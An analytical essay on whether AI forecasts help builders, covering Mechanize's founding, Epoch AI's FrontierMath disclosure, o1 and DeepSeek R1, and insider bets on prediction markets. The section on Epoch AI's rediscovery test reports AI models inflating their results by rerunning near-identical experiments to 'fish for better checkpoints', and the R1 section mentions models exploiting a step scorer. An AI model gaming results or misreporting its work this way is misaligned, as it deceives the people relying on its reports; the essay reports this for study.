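In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, left with his colleagues Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett to start Mechanize. The company makes simulated workplaces that AI companies use to train their models by having them attempt tasks and scoring the results. Its stated aim is to automate all work. At launch, it estimated the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year and called the potential market "absurdly large".

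Besiroglu told TechCrunch that full automation could make people much richer, and that even if wages fell, people would have income from investments and government benefits. Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* (2025) adds that inventions tend to arrive once the conditions for them exist, whoever makes them, so refusing to take part would change little. This argument weakens the case for Mechanize as well as the case against it, because if someone else would soon have built the same thing, the company does little harm but also brings the promised wealth no closer.

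The founders did not think AGI was near. In the week of the launch, Erdil and Besiroglu appeared on an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast called *AGI is still 30 years away*. Erdil has kept fairly long timelines since. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

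Their reasons for long timelines closely resembled their business plan. In the announcement, they wrote that AI systems were unreliable, handled long contexts badly and could not carry out long plans. These weaknesses can be used both to explain why AGI is far away and to decide what a company should build. The leak claim is usually about people who say that AGI is close, but builders can also learn where the obstacles are from a careful argument that it is distant.

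Lifland told Filan that when work on *AI 2027* began, Kokotajlo felt AI was already very good at most things and mainly needed training on long, multi-step tasks. Kokotajlo and the founders of Mechanize roughly agreed about what was missing, but knowing this did not tell them how long it would take to develop, and their forecasts differed by nearly two decades.

Forecasting and building share skills. Besiroglu and Erdil had found the error in DeepMind's Chinchilla formula using the same mathematics that a company uses to plan a training run. Epoch AI also made FrontierMath, whose answers a computer can check. A training environment is likewise a task with an automatic score, so people who are good at writing tests have much of what they need to build one. But Mechanize was soon offering software engineers $500,000 salaries to build its environments, which suggests that expertise in forecasting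 was not enough.

### Trust and disclosure

Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Cotra's model, was also Epoch AI's main funder. Critics thought money meant for safety had been used to train people who were now speeding AI up. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that the launch seemed to confirm that Epoch's research had been contributing to work on the most advanced systems. One of Epoch's directors joked on X that a "comms crisis" was just what he had wanted for his birthday, acknowledging the anger but not addressing the criticism.

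Another critic argued that forecasters rely on people speaking freely to them, and that fewer will do so if forecasters later use what they hear to profit from the AI boom. A defender asked what the founders had misused. A doctor's duty of confidentiality covers specific information, such as a patient's records. A rule against using anything you learned from people in ways they would dislike is far broader, and would have stopped former OpenAI employees such as Kokotajlo from drawing on their experience to warn the public. When pressed, the critic said the bad action was recklessly accelerating AI. If so, the objection is to what Mechanize does, and it would apply equally to founders who had never worked at Epoch.

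Epoch had already had a clearer disclosure problem. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but Epoch's contract barred it from saying so until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Besiroglu, then at Epoch, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. Anyone using o3's FrontierMath score to forecast AI progress had good reason to want to know that OpenAI had paid for the test.

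Formal rules cover only part of this. The EU's AI Act requires the scientists on its advisory panel to be independent of AI developers and to publicly declare their interests. Employers use confidentiality agreements to protect trade secrets, and OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand in May 2024 after it became public. None of these rules would have stopped Epoch's staff from founding Mechanize, or required them to tell the people they consulted that they might do so.

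### Whether forecasts move investment

Critics of *AI 2027* have called it a pitch for OpenAI's investors, because a company that may soon automate most work looks like a very good investment. Lifland told Filan that the response to the scenario was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. This attention does not show that the scenario brought AI companies more money.

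Share prices can't show whether AI 2027 had an effect. It came out on 3 April 2025, the day after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. American shares fell by nearly 5% that day, which would have hidden any effect of the scenario. The largest spending plans were also made before it came out. By February 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had said they would invest more than $300 billion that year, much of it in data centres.

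Before another widely discussed paper on timelines was published, its corresponding author worried that it would attract investors. The author later wrote that this mostly hadn't happened. Nvidia's share price didn't noticeably rise. The venture capitalists who got in touch wanted to fund small companies that build products on top of existing models, because few of them had enough money to invest in the leading developers. The author admitted that the largest investors probably had better information of their own and so had no reason to call. This is weak evidence, though the author was looking for the effect.

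Forecasters can attract money more directly by starting a company. Mechanize's investors included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and Patel, who had just interviewed two of the company's founders about why AGI was 30 years away. A late date for AGI did not deter the investors, since a company that sells training material can make money long before anyone automates all work.

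## What announcements and insider bets reveal

Readers of *AI 2027* had to decide whether to believe it, but they don't need to trust a forecaster once a company announces a capability and lets people try it. A bet by someone who has seen the company's launch calendar is nearly as convincing as evidence of the launch date. If even these signals only slightly help rivals build the capability, an ordinary forecast of its arrival date should help them less.

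How much a signal helps a rival depends on what the rival is missing. Suppose a company has ten ideas for training a language model to reason better, and each takes a month to test. If exactly one works and the company tries them in random order, it will find the right one after 5.5 months on average. News of a competitor's success may decide whether the company starts or finishes this search, even though it doesn't shorten it. Without that news, a company that began with a 10% chance that one of the ten would work should be down to about 5% after five failures, and could sensibly give up. If it knows that one of them works, it will carry on, as governments did once Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible. If the announcement also narrows the ten ideas to three, the average search falls to two months.

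### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long "chain of thought" before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives o1's results on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students. The previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the 2024 problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Two graphs show accuracy rising steadily as OpenAI used more compute to train the model and as it gave the model more time to answer.

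The announcement described the method only in general terms. OpenAI credited a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively and needed little data. It didn't specify the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored answers. It published a few sample chains of thought but hid the rest from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It released an early version, o1-preview, the same day, so rivals could see for themselves that the model worked.

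Outsiders tried to infer the rest from the announcement. *o1 a technical primer* reports one researcher's view that people could reconstruct quite a lot from its wording. The primer concluded that o1 had no separate search program and had instead learned to explore different approaches within its chain of thought. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* worked from the same few sentences. Both offered educated guesses, and a team that acted on them risked spending months on a wrong one.

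DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a preview of a similar model on 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. In January 2025 it published the finished model, R1, and its training method. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the same AIME problems, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1.

DeepSeek's method was surprisingly simple. It applied reinforcement learning to its own language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using problems whose answers a program could check. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and a further one for using the required format. It wrote a group of answers to each problem, and DeepSeek scored each answer against the rest of its group:

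advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the 4 correct ones each earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. Comparing answers with one another also means DeepSeek doesn't have to train a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be.

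DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, without showing it how to reason. Over thousands of training steps, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and added further rounds of training.

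### How much credit the announcement deserves

DeepSeek already had much of what it needed. It had worked on reinforcement learning for mathematics in 2023, and in early 2024, months before o1, it had published its method for comparing answers in a paper on mathematical reasoning. These earlier projects relied heavily on supervised data (examples with the right output attached), which takes a long time to collect. The new step was to let a strong model learn long chains of thought from rewards alone.

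*DeepSeek-R1* credits o1 as the first model to improve its answers by lengthening its chain of thought, but calls how to do this well "an open question for the research community". DeepSeek had to find its own method, and it reports two failed attempts. In one, it scored each step of a solution as well as the final answer, but it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and models learned to exploit the scorer. In the other, it tried the kind of search that Google's AlphaGo used to choose moves in Go. A text can continue in far more ways at each point than a board game can, and DeepSeek couldn't train a model to judge half-finished answers well enough. If o1 uses neither technique, OpenAI could have saved DeepSeek some of this work by saying so in its announcement.

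Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 in the same week as R1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses it alongside o1 and R1 and notes the model's emphasis on reinforcement learning with long texts. The two companies might have released reasoning models at the same time because both were reacting to o1, or because both had drawn on the same public research.

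DeepSeek also needed a strong model to start from, and it released V3 only in December 2024. When it applied the same kind of training to a model with 32 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of V3's size, the result solved only 47% of the AIME problems. R1 could therefore hardly have appeared much sooner, whatever OpenAI had announced. But without o1, DeepSeek might have spent the winter on something else. The announcement probably influenced DeepSeek's priorities more than its method. It may have saved the company several months, but nobody can check this because no comparable company missed the news.

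Even that estimate is too high for the announcement alone, since rivals could also use o1-preview. DeepSeek's access was limited, though. It took its scores for the December version of o1 from official reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

### What publishing the method added

Many more groups could act on R1 than on o1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists reports of reasoning models that came after R1. By the end of March 2025, Open-Reasoner-Zero had published a replication of R1's basic approach along with the data it used, whereas DeepSeek had not released its own data. In May, Alibaba used a recipe similar to R1's for its new Qwen 3 models.

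*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the results of groups that soon improved on the recipe. One method, VAPO, reached 60.4% on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same 32-billion-parameter starting model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DeepSeek's paper, because DeepSeek had also released the trained models. The Skywork team, for example, started from a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and raised its score from 55.5% to 69.8%.

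The imitation results also suggest that OpenAI hid the right thing when it published its graphs but kept almost all of o1's reasoning private. DeepSeek had R1 write solutions to a large set of problems and trained smaller models to copy them. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% after this training, compared with 47% when it practised on problems itself. For a team with a small model, a large supply of a strong model's written reasoning was more useful than the method that produced it.

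### Epoch AI's rediscovery test

The history of o1 and R1 can't show what DeepSeek would have done without the announcement. Researchers can run something closer to an experiment with AI models by choosing a discovery published after a model's training data ends and testing whether the model can make it independently.

Epoch AI did this in October 2026. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to develop a new technique for training a language model after pre-training. The technique had to beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen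 and Bye, 2026) summarises a longer report of the same title (Owen, 2026).

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models reported inflated results because they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. The best of ten runs that differ only by chance scores, on average, about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, so a useless method can look like a good one. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Epoch AI excluded these gains, but an outsider who relied on the models' write-ups would have thought rediscovery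 much easier than it was.

Epoch AI also tested models that had information about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but stopped after several experiments went badly. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the paper's result.

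These results are evidence against the idea that a capable builder needs only a goal to find a method. The request gave some evidence that the existing technique could be beaten, since few people would pay for thousands of hours of processor time on a hopeless problem. But it didn't indicate which approach to take, and Sol and Fable 5 made almost no progress. The models that knew the approach still struggled to make it work, as the engineers in MacIntyre's wheel example would have struggled with the axle.

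The test provides less evidence about the hints a forecaster might drop. To measure their effect, Epoch AI would need to tell another group of models only that somebody had made a large gain by having a model learn from its own mistakes. If this group did nearly as well as the models that had the paper, the leak claim would look strong for mechanism forecasts. If it did no better than Sol, the details would matter more than the idea. Two models and one discovery are also a small sample, and SDPO may be unusually hard to find. A rival company would have a staff of researchers and could try for months.

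Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a related test of AI agents on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600, or 21% fewer. In earlier experiments the agents had struggled to find new ideas, possibly because they focused too much on other people's entries, so this time the company gave them no internet access. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that helped were all similar to published ones, so the agents could make progress by recombining known techniques. That resembles DeepSeek's position in 2024 more closely than the search for SDPO does, because most of R1's ingredients were public before o1.

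### Bets on inside information

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 and sells for 20 cents, traders as a group put the chance at about 20%. Markets offer contracts on when AI companies will release their next models, and some employees at those companies know the planned dates.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company releases a model by 30 June, and an employee knows that the launch is set for 15 June. She buys 50,000 contracts at an average of 40 cents each, pushing the price from 20 cents to 60. She spends $20,000 and makes a profit of $30,000 when the model comes out. A rival watching the price sees the implied probability of a release by 30 June rise from 20% to 60%. It might bring forward its own launch or cut its prices, but it learns nothing from the trade about how the company trained the model.

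The best-documented case at an AI company involved bets on Google search trends rather than on a model. In 2026 American authorities charged a Google information security engineer with fraud over bets on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. They say he made more than $1 million by betting on what people were searching for on Google, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). *Polymarket-Skandal* (2026), a German news report, puts the winnings at $1.2 million and says he used internal data for Year in Search, Google's annual list of popular searches.

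If the charge is right, he could forecast the list almost perfectly because he had seen it, and he didn't need to know how Google compiles it. Similarly, lawyers, advertising staff and the people who prepare the servers all have to know a model's release date, but they don't need to know how to build the model. An accurate bet on a launch is therefore poor evidence that the bettor understands the model. The person who withdrew from a forecasting question after learning GPT-4's test score early had the same kind of advantage.

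Outsiders can sometimes spot such bets as they happen. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 bets on unlikely outcomes on Polymarket, where anyone can see the trades but not the traders' names. It sorted the 12,355 accounts that placed them by behaviour, labelled 556 as potential insiders, and identified 152 suspicious accounts in markets on military events. Its main warning was that if speculators can notice insider bets and act on them immediately, foreign armies and intelligence agencies can too. An AI company could watch bets on its rivals in the same way, though much less would be at stake.

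Tarek Mansour, who runs the rival market Kalshi, argues that open trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). That may deter employees who expect to be caught. But competitors can also learn from the visible trades that help investigators, and they keep that information even if the employee is caught a month later.

American law already covers some of this. Since 2011 a federal rule has barred people from trading derivatives on misappropriated information, such as information used in breach of a duty of confidentiality to an employer. Federal law's reach over prediction markets is less settled, and Stephanie describes federal regulators and state governments as still in conflict over them in October 2026. The markets have their own reasons to curb insider trading, and ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that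 they are racing to do so. Rules like these protect other traders and employers' secrets. They would also keep some launch dates private, though slowing AI down is not their purpose.

A contract's wording limits what its price can reveal. A market on a release date reveals part of a schedule. A market on the best score in a mathematics exam could reveal that a company's model has reached a new level of ability, which is closer to what OpenAI announced in September 2024. A market on the training method could reveal a research direction, but it would be hard to run because someone has to determine the right answer, and companies often never publish their methods.

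Even a release date is a poor guide to when a capability arrives. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so a correct forecast of the release would have dated the capability seven months too late.

### Comparing the signals

| Signal | That it works | Direction | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement of o1, with o1-preview | Yes | Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought | Already released | No |
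| DeepSeek's R1 paper, with the trained models | Yes | Yes | Already released | Most of it |
| Epoch AI's request to Sol and Fable 5 | Only a hint | Training after pre-training | No | No |
| An insider's bet on a release date | Only that a launch is planned | No | Yes | No |

An ordinary arrival-date forecast most resembles the insider bet, but readers have less reason to trust it. Rivals who learn a launch date can adjust their plans by weeks. Rivals who saw o1 working and knew roughly how it was trained may have gained months, but only if they already had a strong model and experience with reinforcement learning. It is hard to see how a bare date from an outside forecaster could help them more than that, unless it persuaded them to start work they would otherwise have ignored.

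This limit doesn't apply to mechanism forecasts. OpenAI announced o1 after building it, so the announcement could help only the companies that were behind OpenAI. A forecaster who identifies the right method years earlier could help every company, including the leader. Suppose somebody had written in 2022 that developers would get long, careful reasoning by rewarding a strong language model only for correct final answers. Few people would have believed it, but anyone who did would have learned more about how to build R1 than OpenAI disclosed two years later.
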